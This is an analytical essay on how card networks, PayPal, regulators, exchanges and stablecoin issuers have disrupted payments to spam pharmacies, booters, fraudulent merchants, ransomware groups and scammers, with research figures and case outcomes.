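The card networks relied on contracts that the merchants' banks had already signed, so no American bank had to refuse a payment its own customer had chosen to make, as it would have under the blacklist that Levchenko and colleagues had proposed. In September 2011, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade association, announced a website where its members could report shops and leave the tracing to others.

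### Two years of test purchases

McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programs and 15 sellers of pirated software. Banks authorised 429 of them. The researchers counted 30 acquiring banks, but five handled only one or two purchases and were probably failed trials. As in the earlier study, they paid only with Visa.

Twelve banks handled most of the pharmacy purchases, but the leading banks changed over time. DnB Nord closed virtually all its accounts for these shops in February 2011, and Azerigazbank handled far fewer purchases after researchers named it. The pharmacies moved to other banks in Azerbaijan and Latvia, then to Mauritius and Georgia, and some later moved to China. Payments stayed fairly concentrated, but a defender targeting the original three banks would have had an outdated list by the end of 2011.

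The programs differed in how they prepared for losing an account. Mailien used one account at a time, and the researchers' orders failed while it was switching accounts. RxCash kept at least two accounts at the same bank. 33Drugs (also known as DrugRevenue) used accounts at four banks between July 2011 and January 2012. Using several banks took more money and effort, but no single bank could cut the program off.

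The complaints began in November 2011. The researchers had details of about 170 complaints, against accounts used by more than 25 programs. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days. The pharmacy program PharmCash took longer to lose its accounts at a bank in Mauritius and a bank in Georgia, but both were gone within two months. It then opened another account at each bank, lost those after more complaints, and moved to two banks in China.

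### After an account disappeared

Merchant accounts also close for other reasons, such as too many disputed charges, so the researchers needed a comparison. They identified each account by its merchant descriptor, the seller's name on a card statement. When an account stopped appearing in their purchases, they looked at what happened when they next ordered from the same program. Brand owners had complained about 48 of these accounts, and the researchers knew of no complaints about the other 185.

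| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Different bank, account seen before | 15 (11%) | 9 (28%) | 5 (11%) | 4 (25%) |
| Different bank, new account | 51 (36%) | 16 (50%) | 13 (30%) | 4 (25%) |
| No more successful purchases | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |
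| **Total** | **141** | **32** | **44** | **16** |

After a complaint, 69% of next purchases went through a different bank and 10% went through the same one. Without a complaint, the figures were 45% and 36%. A seller that drew a complaint therefore usually lost its relationship with the bank as well as the account. It probably also lost its holdback, which McCoy and colleagues say could exceed $1 million in many cases.

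Whether complaints stopped anyone from selling is much less clear. Purchases failed for the rest of the study in 21% of cases with a complaint and 18% without. Among pharmacies, the failure rate was lower after a complaint. For software, it was about twice as high after a complaint, but this is based on only 16 accounts. If complaints made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

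Many sellers also seem to have had backup accounts. Of the 33 purchases that moved to a different bank after a complaint, 13 went through an account the researchers had seen before. Those sellers may not have needed to spend weeks looking for a new bank.

Brand owners also didn't choose their targets at random. They may have started with large programs, which had more money to recover with, and this would make complaints look less effective than they were. All the complaints came after Visa had tightened its rules, when any account was harder to replace, which could make complaints look more effective. But the group without complaints includes sellers that DnB Nord expelled, who also had to change banks, and this could make complaints look less effective.

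A banking crisis also hit software sellers in the month of the complaints. Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks they had relied on, got into trouble after Lithuania nationalised Bankas Snoras because of a massive fraud. Krajbanka's troubles may have made it harder for sellers to recover from the complaints, but are unlikely to explain everything that followed. The bank had processed only seven of the researchers' software purchases, while Latvijas Pasta Banka had processed 55.

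### Why software sales collapsed

The best evidence that the complaints worked against software sellers comes from the sellers. In late November 2011, the affiliate program OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. Someone on a Russian-speaking forum wrote that the sun was setting on the business. A week later, another post there claimed that all the affiliate programs selling software had closed.

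This was an exaggeration, since at least two programs kept their banks and others tried eleven new banks. But many of those attempts didn't last, and McCoy and colleagues describe the result as the "decimation" of credit card sales of pirated software. They didn't measure the sellers' revenue, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

Ten of the 15 banks that processed software purchases also processed pharmacy purchases, so a difference in the supply of banks can't easily explain why the software trade collapsed and the pharmacy trade didn't. The researchers attributed the collapse to the way one large software manufacturer ran its campaign, complaining about every program and then about each new account a program opened. Even a bank that specialised in risky merchants had little reason to accept one that would draw a complaint within weeks.

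It probably helped the manufacturer that 13 programs selling software at first spread their payments over the same four banks, apparently through a shared intermediary. Pharmacies were more numerous, more profitable and more sophisticated, and brand owners pursued them less thoroughly.

RX-Promotion's balance sheet gives a rough idea of what a more persistent campaign could have done to a pharmacy. Suppose investigators need three days to find a new account, the bank closes it 30 days later, and the program needs 14 days to replace it. The program can then take cards on 33 days out of every 47, or about 70% of the time. RX-Promotion could have survived a 30% fall in sales, but each closure might also have cost it the 10% of revenue that the bank was holding:

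| For every $100 of normal sales | No closures | Repeated closures | Repeated closures, with a backup account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 | $70 | $100 |
| Left after direct costs | $29 | $20 | $29 |
| Overheads | $13 | $13 | $13 |
| Lost holdback | $0 | $7 | $10 |
| **Profit** | **$16** | **About $0** | **$6** |

Setup fees for the new accounts would probably push the program without a backup into a loss. A program with a backup can stay open, but it still loses most of its profit because each bank keeps part of the program's earnings. The estimate assumes that the bank always keeps the whole holdback, that the program can't raise its prices, and that somebody keeps making test purchases for as long as the program survives.

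### How sellers tried to avoid complaints

A brand owner can't trace a shop's bank unless the shop accepts a test order, so sellers tried to recognise the test buyers. Over two years, 14 pharmacy programs phoned the researchers to check their details, usually after a first order. RxCashCow and 33Drugs began to ask for scans of driving licences and credit cards. Club-First asked for a prescription, although it had attracted customers by not requiring one. Its operator had complained on a forum about large numbers of test purchases.

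These checks made undercover buying slower and more expensive, but they also put off real customers. After RxCashCow introduced its rule in January 2012, one affiliate reported that sales to new customers had fallen to zero, and another was completing only about 10% of orders. A customer who wants a quick, private purchase may leave when asked for a document, while an investigator can prepare a false one in advance.

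Some shops rejected cards from particular issuing banks, so the researchers needed cards from several issuers to continue. 4RX stopped offering Visa to American customers after losing several accounts, but still offered it to visitors with European internet addresses. Other programs accepted orders only from existing customers. The share of repeat orders at GlavMed and SpamIt suggests that this policy would have cost programs like those more than 60% of their sales. Sales would then have kept shrinking as existing customers stopped buying.

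Only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, so two programs selling pirated software removed the complaining manufacturer's products and continued to sell pirated copies of other companies' software. Their banks kept the accounts open despite several complaints. The other manufacturers could have complained too, but the campaign wasn't organised well enough for that.

Pharmacies tried replacing brand names with generic ones, such as Viagra with sildenafil. This weakened the trademark case against them, but fewer customers would have recognised the generic names. The researchers weren't sure the change would work, because the card networks might also have been able to act against patent infringement.

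Sellers also disguised their line of business. In 2010, close to 90% of the researchers' pharmacy transactions had the correct category code. After Visa singled out pharmacies as high-risk, almost half of the transactions in an eight-month period had a false code, and closer to 70% did in the last two months. Shops passed themselves off as cosmetics sellers and grocery stores. This would have been a serious problem for the proposed blacklist, which relied on accurate codes.

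Other sellers ran their payments through an unrelated company's account. The researchers found pharmacy sales in the account of an online wallet provider, and software sales in the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Using a false code or someone else's account breaks the card networks' rules whatever the shop sells, so a complaint doesn't have to come from a brand owner. Many banks close such accounts as soon as they learn of them.

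A few programs tried to replace cards with Western Union, direct bank payments, cash on delivery, PayPal or Bitcoin. Cards had brought in more than 95% of revenue at one large pharmacy business. McCoy and colleagues heard of no software seller that had successfully switched to PayPal or Bitcoin by 2012.

### PayPal and the booters

Most booters were too small to have their own merchant accounts. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) put the upfront capital, fees and potential fines for a merchant account at $25,000 to $50,000. The booters whose finances it examined took in between about $2,000 and $25,000 a month. Most booters relied on PayPal instead.

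PayPal looks like a poor chokepoint when judged by switching costs, because a new account is quick and cheap to open. Booters were already going through about one account every eight days. The researchers watched 23 booters for about six weeks from April 2014, then began reporting their accounts to PayPal. PayPal froze the accounts it found in violation of its terms, along with any money in them, and searched for more on its own.

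| | Before the reports | After |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal accounts used | 119 | 133 |
| Average life of an account | 7.8 days | 3.1 days |
| Time when PayPal was unavailable | 20% | 63% |

The share of booters able to take PayPal fell from 70–80% to about 50% within a day or two, and later dropped as low as 10%. Seven of the 23 booters closed, though the study had no control group and some of them might have closed anyway. The researchers had also selected booters that were doing fairly well with PayPal in the first six weeks, so some decline was likely. But the drop began too suddenly for the selection to be the main explanation.

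Only two booters avoided long interruptions, by constantly replacing their accounts. One used 22 accounts after the reports began, and they lasted less than two days on average. The researchers' software kept finding the new accounts. Some booters responded by hiding the link between their website and PayPal, or by making customers request payment details from staff. Both created more work for investigators, but the second also created more work for the booter and drove away customers who wanted instant access.

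The booters had to keep trying to get PayPal accounts because their customers didn't like the alternatives. Lizard Stresser accepted only Bitcoin, and less than 2% of its registered users paid, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that also accepted PayPal. Lizard Stresser was in the news at the time, so many of its users may have signed up out of curiosity. Still, 42 of its 225 support tickets came from people who wanted to pay with PayPal.

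A longer record comes from vDOS, a large booter whose database leaked in 2016. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy found in *Booted* that it had earned more than $597,000 in two years. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), its revenue peaked at over $42,000 a month just before PayPal acted against it in the summer of 2015, and had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month in the records.

In August 2015, the booter vDOS's PayPal income was $12,458 below its recent average. Its Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, which made up only about half the loss. In September it took in $18,167 through other companies that accepted cards, but this income had shrunk to $1,700 a month by June 2016, probably because those companies discovered what the payments were for. The number of attacks fell from almost 100,000 a month to almost 60,000.

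An anonymous commenter on the KrebsOnSecurity article disputed that vDOS was worse off, claiming that PayPal had been freezing vDOS's accounts for years and that the owners usually received less than half of the PayPal money, so $20,000 in Bitcoin was an improvement. This could be true of the owners' income if the published figures count what customers paid rather than what the owners could withdraw, but it doesn't explain why attacks fell by 40%.

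The fall in vDOS's revenue lasted almost a year, much longer than the six weeks it took attacks to recover from the 2022 domain seizures. But the two measurements aren't equivalent, because the first covers only one booter and the second covers the whole market. Most of vDOS's PayPal customers never came back, and the leaked records can't show how many went to a competitor.

### Lawful merchants and Operation Choke Point

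After a complaint, the bank decides whether to close the merchant's account, without a hearing before a judge. The bank has more to fear from the card network if it keeps a bad merchant than if it drops a good one. McCoy and colleagues didn't measure how often complaints were mistaken, but they found that new accounts for online pharmacies had become extremely difficult to get, and lawful pharmacies have to apply through the same banks and brokers as unlawful ones.

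A merchant expelled by mistake can also have trouble finding another bank. Two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, explain in their *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026) that when a bank or payment processor expels a merchant for misconduct, it must report the reason to the card networks. Other processors check the resulting list before they accept any merchant.

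The American government was accused of causing this kind of harm with Operation Choke Point, which the Department of Justice began in 2013. The operation investigated banks and processors that gave fraudulent merchants access to customers' accounts. Critics in Congress said it pushed banks to abandon lawful businesses, especially payday lenders and gun sellers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, had earlier published a list of high-risk merchant types that put firearms and tobacco sales alongside Ponzi schemes. It withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

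A bank can drop a whole industry without being explicitly ordered to. If it earns a few thousand dollars a year from a small lender and an investigation would cost far more, the safest decision is to stop serving small lenders. The government can therefore harm lawful merchants even if it investigates only real fraud.

Political pressure has since shifted toward keeping accounts open. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", meaning the refusal of financial services because of someone's politics, religion or lawful business. The order directed regulators to stop citing a bank's reputation as a reason to discourage it from serving particular customers, and called for decisions based on individual, objective assessments of risk.

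Complaints backed by a test purchase fit this standard fairly well, because they provide evidence about one merchant. Visa's 2011 restrictions on high-risk categories fit it less well, since they made accounts more difficult to get for every online pharmacy. Defenders of the restrictions could reply that an honest pharmacy can still prove it has a licence, but this is only convincing if banks are willing to take the time to check.

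The FTC continued to sue processors after Operation Choke Point ended. It told Congress in 2018 that it would act when a processor helped a merchant hide fraud or turned "a blind eye" to it. In September 2026, Ferguson and Meador went further, saying the FTC must prove that the processor knew about the misconduct, should have known, or consciously avoided finding out. The FTC had presented such evidence in earlier cases but had never formally accepted that the law required it.

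They argue that any processor that accepts new merchants will eventually handle a fraudulent payment, however careful it is. If the FTC could punish the processor for that alone, processors would accept only well-established merchants, and honest startups would lose access to cards. The requirement gives processors less reason to reject whole industries. However, it doesn't protect merchants, so a shop that loses its account by mistake gains no right to appeal.

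The card networks' private rules also carry more legal weight as a result. The FTC will treat a processor as knowing whatever it would have found by doing the checks those rules require. A settlement announced the same day forbids the processor Nuvei from serving merchants on Mastercard's list of high-risk merchants, so a card network's list can now determine whom a company may serve under a court order.

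### Recent cases against payment processors

The FTC sues processors partly because it can rarely reach the scammers. Ferguson and Meador note that scammers already breaking criminal laws from thousands of miles away have little fear of an American civil lawsuit. Truth in Advertising's *FTC Actions against Payment Processors* counts 43 federal lawsuits and one administrative case between 2001 and April 2023, or about two a year. A few of these concern companies that misled small businesses about the fees they charged. Courts restricted the processors' business in at least 35 cases.

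Nuvei, a Canadian payment processor, agreed to pay $4.85 million to settle FTC allegations that it processed more than $30 million between 2017 and 2023 for Reimage, which frightened people with fake virus warnings and then sold them repair software and telephone support. According to National Law Review's *FTC Announces Settlement and Articulates Knowledge Standard for Payment-Processor Liability*, Nuvei allegedly hid the business by spreading Reimage's sales over many accounts, so that none had enough disputed charges to alert the card networks. It also allegedly submitted applications with stand-in directors and false business locations.

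This resembles what fake-antivirus sellers did around 2010, except that here the processor allegedly helped. A card network warned and fined Nuvei over Reimage in early 2020, but Nuvei allegedly kept processing Reimage's payments for about three more years. If the allegations are true, they weaken the optimistic conclusion from 2012, when most accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. A fine may not stop a processor that earns more by keeping the merchant and knows how to disguise it.

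Reimage could also take cards through Paddle, a European company. In its settlement with the FTC (2025), Paddle agreed to pay $5 million, screen its clients and report regularly on their transactions. According to PYMNTS's *Paddle to Pay $5 Million to Settle FTC Allegations*, Paddle responded that the case involved two of its more than 6,000 clients. Even a small share of a large processor's clients can do a lot of harm, but many lawful businesses might suffer if a card network cut off the processor completely.

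A second settlement in September 2026 involved Humboldt Merchant Services, which mainly serves gambling and adult entertainment businesses. Payments Dive reports that Humboldt agreed to pay $12 million over claims that it had processed payments for more than 1,000 shell companies, which were fronts for businesses that charged people without permission. The settlement still needed a judge's approval.

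Humboldt's bank had reason for concern by 2015. According to American Banker, consultants for BMO Harris Bank looked at Humboldt's figures that year. One line of business made up 25% of its payments and 66% of its disputed charges, with a dispute rate of 4.6%. If both percentages measure the same transactions, Humboldt's other merchants had a rate of only about 0.8%, and its overall rate was about 1.7%. The bank could have identified the problem from a simple breakdown, but the business continued for another eight years.

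Court orders haven't always changed a processor's behaviour either. In May 2026, a federal judge in Nevada ordered a processor and its executives to pay $6.5 million for violating a 2015 order. National Law Review's *Court Holds Payment Processor in Contempt for Violating FTC Order* (2026) reports that they had processed hundreds of millions of dollars for merchants on Mastercard's high-risk list. They had also helped merchants hide their true dispute rates by adding harmless transactions to the total.

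These penalties look small compared with what a processor can earn from risky merchants. Nuvei's settlement is about 16% of what it allegedly processed for Reimage. That is within the 8% to 20% that processors charged fake-antivirus sellers, so it might do little more than offset the fees. The Nevada sanction is at most about 3% of the payments for merchants on Mastercard's list, assuming "hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million. A processor that expects to pay 3% several years later, and only if the FTC catches it, has little financial reason to turn such merchants away.

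## Ransomware and scam payments after cryptocurrency

Regulators can sue a card processor because it is a company with customers, contracts and a physical address. A Bitcoin payment doesn't need a card processor. The payer sends coins directly to the recipient, and no bank has to approve the transfer or can reverse it. Bitcoin didn't save the sellers of pirated software in 2012, but a company locked out of its own files has more reason to learn how Bitcoin works than someone looking for cheap software.

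Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and its operators demand money for the key. They originally took prepaid vouchers such as MoneyPak and Ukash. Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end*, explain that the vouchers were available only in some countries, so fewer victims could pay. Local law could also force the voucher companies to reverse a payment or trace the recipient. Bitcoin payments need no such company, but criminals still have to pay for most things in ordinary money, so they eventually need someone to buy their coins.

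### From the victim to ordinary money

A ransomware victim usually buys bitcoin at an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and sends it to the address in the ransom note. Many ransomware groups create a new address for each victim, which lets them see who has paid. They then combine the payments and deposit them at an exchange that pays out dollars, euros or rubles. Some groups first use a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to hide where they came from.

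Scammers more often ask for a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to keep its value equal to that of an ordinary currency. The most common is USDT, which the company Tether issues and pegs to the dollar. The scammer moves the tokens through several wallets to a broker, who keeps a commission and pays out the rest in cash or by bank transfer.

Anyone can read the blockchain, the record of Bitcoin transactions, but it lists addresses instead of names. A single transaction often spends coins from several addresses. The sender normally needs the secret key to each one, so the same person probably controls them all, and investigators can group them.

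Huang and colleagues infected their own machines with two kinds of ransomware, Locky and Cerber, to get a few ransom addresses to start from. They sent 0.001 bitcoin to each address in the ransom notes. Locky's operators later spent these payments together with real ransoms, which exposed a group of 7,093 addresses. Any one of the 28 payments to Locky would have been enough to expose the group, whereas a test purchase from a spam pharmacy had revealed only one merchant account.

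The method can miss a lot. The operators of Sage ransomware never moved the researchers' payments, so the researchers couldn't trace them any further. Groups can also keep sets of addresses that they never combine, and the researchers couldn't follow coins through a mixer. To learn which exchange owned an address, they relied on Chainalysis, a company that sells tracing software and employed one of the paper's authors.

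### The exchange that cashed out Locky

Huang and colleagues traced $16.3 million in likely ransoms from 19,750 potential victims over 22 months. Locky's operators sent 41% of their outgoing money, about $3.2 million, to one exchange, the Russian-run BTC-e. Cerber's operators sent 6.8% of theirs to a mixer called BitMixer.

The better-known figure is much higher, but the later paper doesn't support it. The Hacker News (2017) reported, from a presentation by Google researchers, that criminals had cashed out more than 95% of ransomware payments through BTC-e since 2014. Locky's deposits at BTC-e equaled only about a fifth of all the ransoms the paper traced, and some of the remaining money went to addresses that Chainalysis couldn't identify. The 95% may have covered only the money whose destination was known.

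Ransomware operators relied heavily on the exchange BTC-e to cash out until it closed in 2017, after Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, one of its alleged founders. Ransomware declined only briefly, if at all, and by 2020 Chainalysis was counting hundreds of millions of dollars in payments a year. The operators had evidently found other places to sell their coins.

### Garantex and Grinex

One of those places was Garantex, an exchange founded in 2019 that operated mainly from Moscow. According to The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*, customers could bring rubles to its offices in Moscow or St Petersburg and leave with cryptocurrency, which they could exchange for other currencies. American officials traced nearly $6 million on the platform to the ransomware group Conti.

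The United States sanctioned the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex on 5 April 2022. Other exchanges that obeyed the sanctions could refuse transfers from its known addresses, so Garantex started moving its working funds to new addresses every day (US Department of Justice, *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*). It kept operating for almost three more years.

On 6 March 2025, American authorities seized three domains belonging to the Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex, while German and Finnish police took its servers. The Justice Department also reported freezing more than $26 million. The freeze seems to have done the most immediate damage. Garantex announced that Tether had blocked wallets holding more than 2.5 billion rubles and that the exchange was suspending all services, including withdrawals, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *USA seizes domains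 of Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex, freezes $26 mln* (2025).

But a replacement exchange, Grinex, was ready. *Sanctioned Russian Exchange Grinex and Kyrgyzstani Exchange TokenSpot Hit* (2026), by the tracing company TRM Labs, dates its incorporation to December 2024, about three months before the seizure. In January 2025, Garantex also began moving money into A7A5, a new stablecoin pegged to the ruble. Within days of the seizure, Telegram channels connected to Garantex were advertising Grinex. Customers whose money was frozen received the same amount in A7A5, which they could redeem at Grinex.

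The United States sanctioned Grinex on 14 August 2025, more than five months after the seizure. Global Ledger, another tracing company, has published two sets of figures for what followed. The monthly averages in the last column are calculated from its totals:

| | Before the sanctions | First three months after | First eight months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinex's monthly volume | $1.33 billion | $471 million | About $1.16 billion |
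| Monthly volume through large centralized exchanges | $653 million | Not given | About $168 million |

The earlier report suggests that sanctions cut Grinex's business by almost two-thirds, while the later one suggests they cut it by about 13%. The gap is more likely to come from counting different transactions, since the three-month figure includes only USDT, than from monthly volume more than tripling after November. There is better evidence that large exchanges became less willing to deal with Grinex. According to Global Ledger's later count, their share of Grinex's volume fell from over 49% to 14.5%.

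On 16 April 2026, Grinex announced that hackers had stolen about $15 million, and it suspended operations. It blamed the intelligence services of "unfriendly states". TRM Labs couldn't verify that claim, but thought an outside attack was more likely than theft by Grinex's owners. Oddly, an exchange handling around $1 billion a month couldn't survive a loss of $15 million. Sanctions may have made it harder to recover, but that is a guess.

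### What happened to the customers

Russians who wanted to change rubles into cryptocurrency could still use other exchanges. TokenSpot, which TRM Labs considers a likely front for Garantex, was hit in the same attack and reopened the next day. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Rapira, an exchange registered in Georgia with an office in Moscow, had done more than $72 million in business with Grinex. Britain sanctioned Rapira and several similar exchanges on 26 May 2026. In Ukrinform's *Vlasiuk* (2026), a Ukrainian sanctions official says many Garantex customers had moved to these exchanges.

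The ruble stablecoin A7A5 was harder to replace. According to CVJ.CH's *A7A5*, a Russian company deposits rubles at the state-owned bank Promsvyazbank, receives A7A5 tokens and sends them to a supplier abroad. The supplier exchanges them for USDT, mainly on Grinex, and then for local money. The tokens are useful only if someone will exchange them. Crystal Intelligence reports that Grinex was one of only a few places that would redeem A7A5 for rubles, and that activity dropped almost immediately after the exchange closed.

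Elliptic, a British tracing company, said A7A5 trading had fallen by 96%, but the head of Promsvyazbank boasted that turnover had reached nearly $140 billion since the token's launch. Realtid's *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna* points out that the two figures measure different things. The bank's figure is a running total, so it can't fall when trading does. It may also include the same few companies passing tokens back and forth, because a single wallet created after Grinex closed holds more than 94% of the A7A5 on one of its two blockchains.

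On 29 October 2026, KuCoin became the third major exchange that month to announce restrictions on Russian users, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026).

Ransomware was a small part of this business. American officials linked more than $100 million of Garantex's transactions, out of at least $96 billion, to criminals and darknet markets. The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack* cites a higher estimate of at least $1.3 billion, which is still under 2% of the total. Tracing misses some criminal money, but Garantex clearly had many other customers, including Russians cut off from foreign banks. A successor could make money even if every ransomware group stayed away. Garantex's successors also serve Russia, whose government wants a way around sanctions, so they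 have much less reason to cooperate with Western authorities than Azerigazbank had to cooperate with Visa.

### Huione Guarantee and the Prince Group

Scammers in Southeast Asia could buy money laundering services, stolen personal data and fake investment websites on Huione Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace that belonged to the Cambodian company Huione Group. The marketplace held the buyer's money until the seller delivered, so criminals who didn't trust each other could do business. Elliptic estimated that the marketplace had handled at least $27 billion by the time it closed.

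On 1 May 2025, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, proposed cutting Huione Group off from the American banking system. It accused the group of laundering at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. That total is far below Elliptic's because FinCEN counted money it could tie to crimes, while Elliptic counted everything that passed through the marketplace. FinCEN finalized the measure in October.

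Telegram acted faster, banning thousands of accounts linked to Huione Guarantee and a competitor, Xinbi Guarantee, on 13 May 2025. Huione Guarantee announced that it was closing. Many of its sellers moved to Tudou Guarantee, another Telegram marketplace. Huione had bought a 30% stake in Tudou a few months earlier. Elliptic found that within weeks, Tudou was handling nearly as much money each day as Huione Guarantee had. Xinbi rebuilt its channels.

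Telegram was the company best placed to interrupt the trade and could presumably have banned the markets again, but for eight months it chose not to. It told the magazine Wired that it opposed blanket bans, and argued that some Chinese users needed such markets to get around their government's limits on moving money. Tudou stopped its Telegram business in January 2026, after handling more than $12 billion by Elliptic's count.

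American prosecutors have tried to seize money that scammers had collected. On 14 October 2025, they charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, over compounds where trafficked workers were forced to carry out investment scams. They also asked a court to let the government keep 127,271 bitcoin it already held, then worth about $15 billion. The United States and Britain sanctioned the group on the same day. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

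The $15 billion in seized bitcoin is many times what ransomware groups collect in a year, but Prince Group may have lost the coins long before the government seized them. Tracing companies matched them to bitcoin, then worth about $3.5 billion, that disappeared in December 2020 from LuBian, a mining business connected to Prince Group. If Prince Group had already lost the coins, the seizure took away nothing the group could still spend, and its scams had continued for nearly five years without the money. Prosecutors didn't explain at the time how they had obtained the keys. The sanctions and Chen's arrest probably did more to disrupt the business.

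### Freezing a stablecoin

Tether can freeze its USDT tokens remotely, which nobody can do with bitcoin. It adds an address to a blacklist in the software that runs the token, and the tokens at that address can no longer move. Tether reported in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion over links to crime. In one case, the Justice Department asked a court in June 2025 for $225 million in USDT that it had traced to investment scams.

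Tether can freeze the tokens it issues, which gives it more power over a scammer than an acquiring bank had over a spam shop. The bank couldn't reach money the shop had already withdrawn, but Tether can freeze tokens long after the original payment, whether the scammer keeps them at an exchange or in a private wallet.

A criminal can avoid the freeze by converting USDT into a cryptocurrency that has no issuer. The Grinex thief immediately converted the stolen USDT into TRX, the native coin of the Tron blockchain, and then gathered it at one address. Tether's procedure sometimes gives targets time to move their funds, because several employees must approve a freeze and the first approval is publicly visible. AMLBot, a company that sells compliance checks, estimated in 2025 that targets had moved about $78 million during these delays since 2017.

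Criminals could also choose a stablecoin whose issuer ignores American requests. Garantex's customers tried this with A7A5, but they still needed Tether's USDT to pay most people outside Russia. Scammers who want a dollar token that is easy to spend will struggle to avoid Tether for long.

### Ransom payments by year

Chainalysis publishes the most widely quoted estimates of ransomware payments. It finds more ransom addresses as time passes, so its first estimate for a year is usually too low:

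| Year | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $350 million | $905 million |
| 2021 | $602 million | $983 million |
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $814 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | |

Ransomware payments fell in 2022, reached a record in 2023 and fell again in 2024. The reported fall of 8% in 2025 is doubtful because it compares the first estimate for 2025 with a revised estimate for 2024. The first estimates for the two years are almost equal. If Chainalysis later raises the 2025 figure by 10%, as it did for 2024, the decline will disappear.

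The total depends on three things:

total payments = attacks × share of victims who pay × average payment

Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware groups for victims, reports that the share of its clients who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 25% at the end of 2024. Better backups are one likely reason, since a company that can restore its files doesn't need the attackers' decryption key. Victims have also learned that paying may not stop criminals from publishing stolen data. And an American company that pays a sanctioned group can face a penalty even if it didn't know who the attackers were. The figures don't show how much each of these reasons contributed. Coveware's clients also aren't typical victims, because they hired a negotiator.

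Takedowns are the main rival explanation for the decline in 2024. Police disrupted LockBit that February. The next month, the operators of another large service, ALPHV, kept a $22 million ransom from Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, and vanished without paying the affiliate who carried out the attack. Affiliates then had good reason to distrust the big services.

The number of attacks might help show whether takedowns or refusals to pay explain the fall in payments, since a successful takedown should reduce attacks, while more refusals might not. Chainalysis reported that ransomware groups claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024. If attacks rose by the same proportion, the groups earned about 39% less per attack. But the groups mostly name victims who haven't paid, so the count would rise if more victims refused, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.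 Some of the claims are also false. The evidence fits refusal better than takedowns, at least for 2025, but it doesn't measure how much either contributed.

Chainalysis and its competitors sell tracing to banks and governments, so they benefit when people believe cryptocurrency crime is large and traceable. Outsiders can't easily check their work, because the companies don't publish most of the addresses they have identified. Huang and colleagues did publish their method, and described their total as probably conservative.

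### Should governments ban ransom payments?

Exchanges, mixers and stablecoin issuers handle the money after the victim has paid. A ban on ransom payments would be meant to keep victims from paying at all. Supporters argue that each payment helps one victim and finances attacks on others, so victims as a group would be better off if none of them paid. A ban could also strengthen the position of a manager who wants to refuse.

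In July 2025, the British government said it would go ahead with a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy companies and hospitals. Other businesses would have to notify the government before paying. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to its consultation supported the ban. North Carolina and Florida had already forbidden their public agencies to pay.

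Opponents of a ban on ransom payments worry most about victims who can't recover without paying. A hospital without backups might have to turn patients away for weeks, and a small company might go bankrupt. Some victims would pay secretly, and police would then learn less about the attackers. The Ransomware Task Force, a group of companies, officials and researchers convened by an American think tank, concluded in 2024 that a ban would be premature until organisations were better prepared.

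To make attacks unprofitable, a ban also has to stop nearly all victims from paying. If an attack costs the criminals $5,000 and a victim who pays hands over $200,000, the criminals break even when one victim in 40 pays. Cutting the share who pay from 25% to 10% would reduce their revenue by 60%, but they would still take in four times what they spent. A ban that covers only some organisations could work better for those organisations, because criminals can choose other targets, but some of the harm would then shift to businesses outside the ban.

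Huang and colleagues faced this problem on a small scale when they found a way to divert Cerber's victims from its payment pages, which would have cut off the group's income. They decided against it because the victims would also have lost their chance to recover their files. When a payment to a spam pharmacy was blocked, the customer lost at most some cheap tablets.

### Did criminals move from one business to another?

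If pressure on spam and fake antivirus only pushed criminals into ransomware and scams, society may have gained little from it. In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019) repeated their 2012 study and found much the same overall pattern. Clayton (2020), a co-author, summarises the cost per person as hundreds of dollars for tax and benefit fraud, tens of dollars for older kinds of fraud that had moved online, and around ten cents for crimes that exist only because of computers.

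These totals are too coarse to test for displacement. A criminal who switched from fake antivirus to ransomware would have stayed in the ten-cent category, so the total might not have changed. The individual crimes are more informative. In a summary quoted in Schneier's *The Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), Clayton reported that fake antivirus had almost disappeared while technical support scams were growing very quickly. Support scammers also invent infections, but they talk to victims by phone and can ask for gift cards or bank transfers instead of a card payment that the victim might dispute.

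Different people may have taken up the fake-antivirus sellers' method, since many of those sellers were in Eastern Europe while many support scams came from call centres in India. The new scammers could have copied the idea or filled a gap that the old ones left. In either case, the pressure on merchant accounts would have helped victims less.

Complaints to the FBI show how much the mix has changed since then:

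| Reported American losses | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $222 million | $6.57 billion |
| Fake business emails that redirect payments | $1.78 billion | $2.77 billion |
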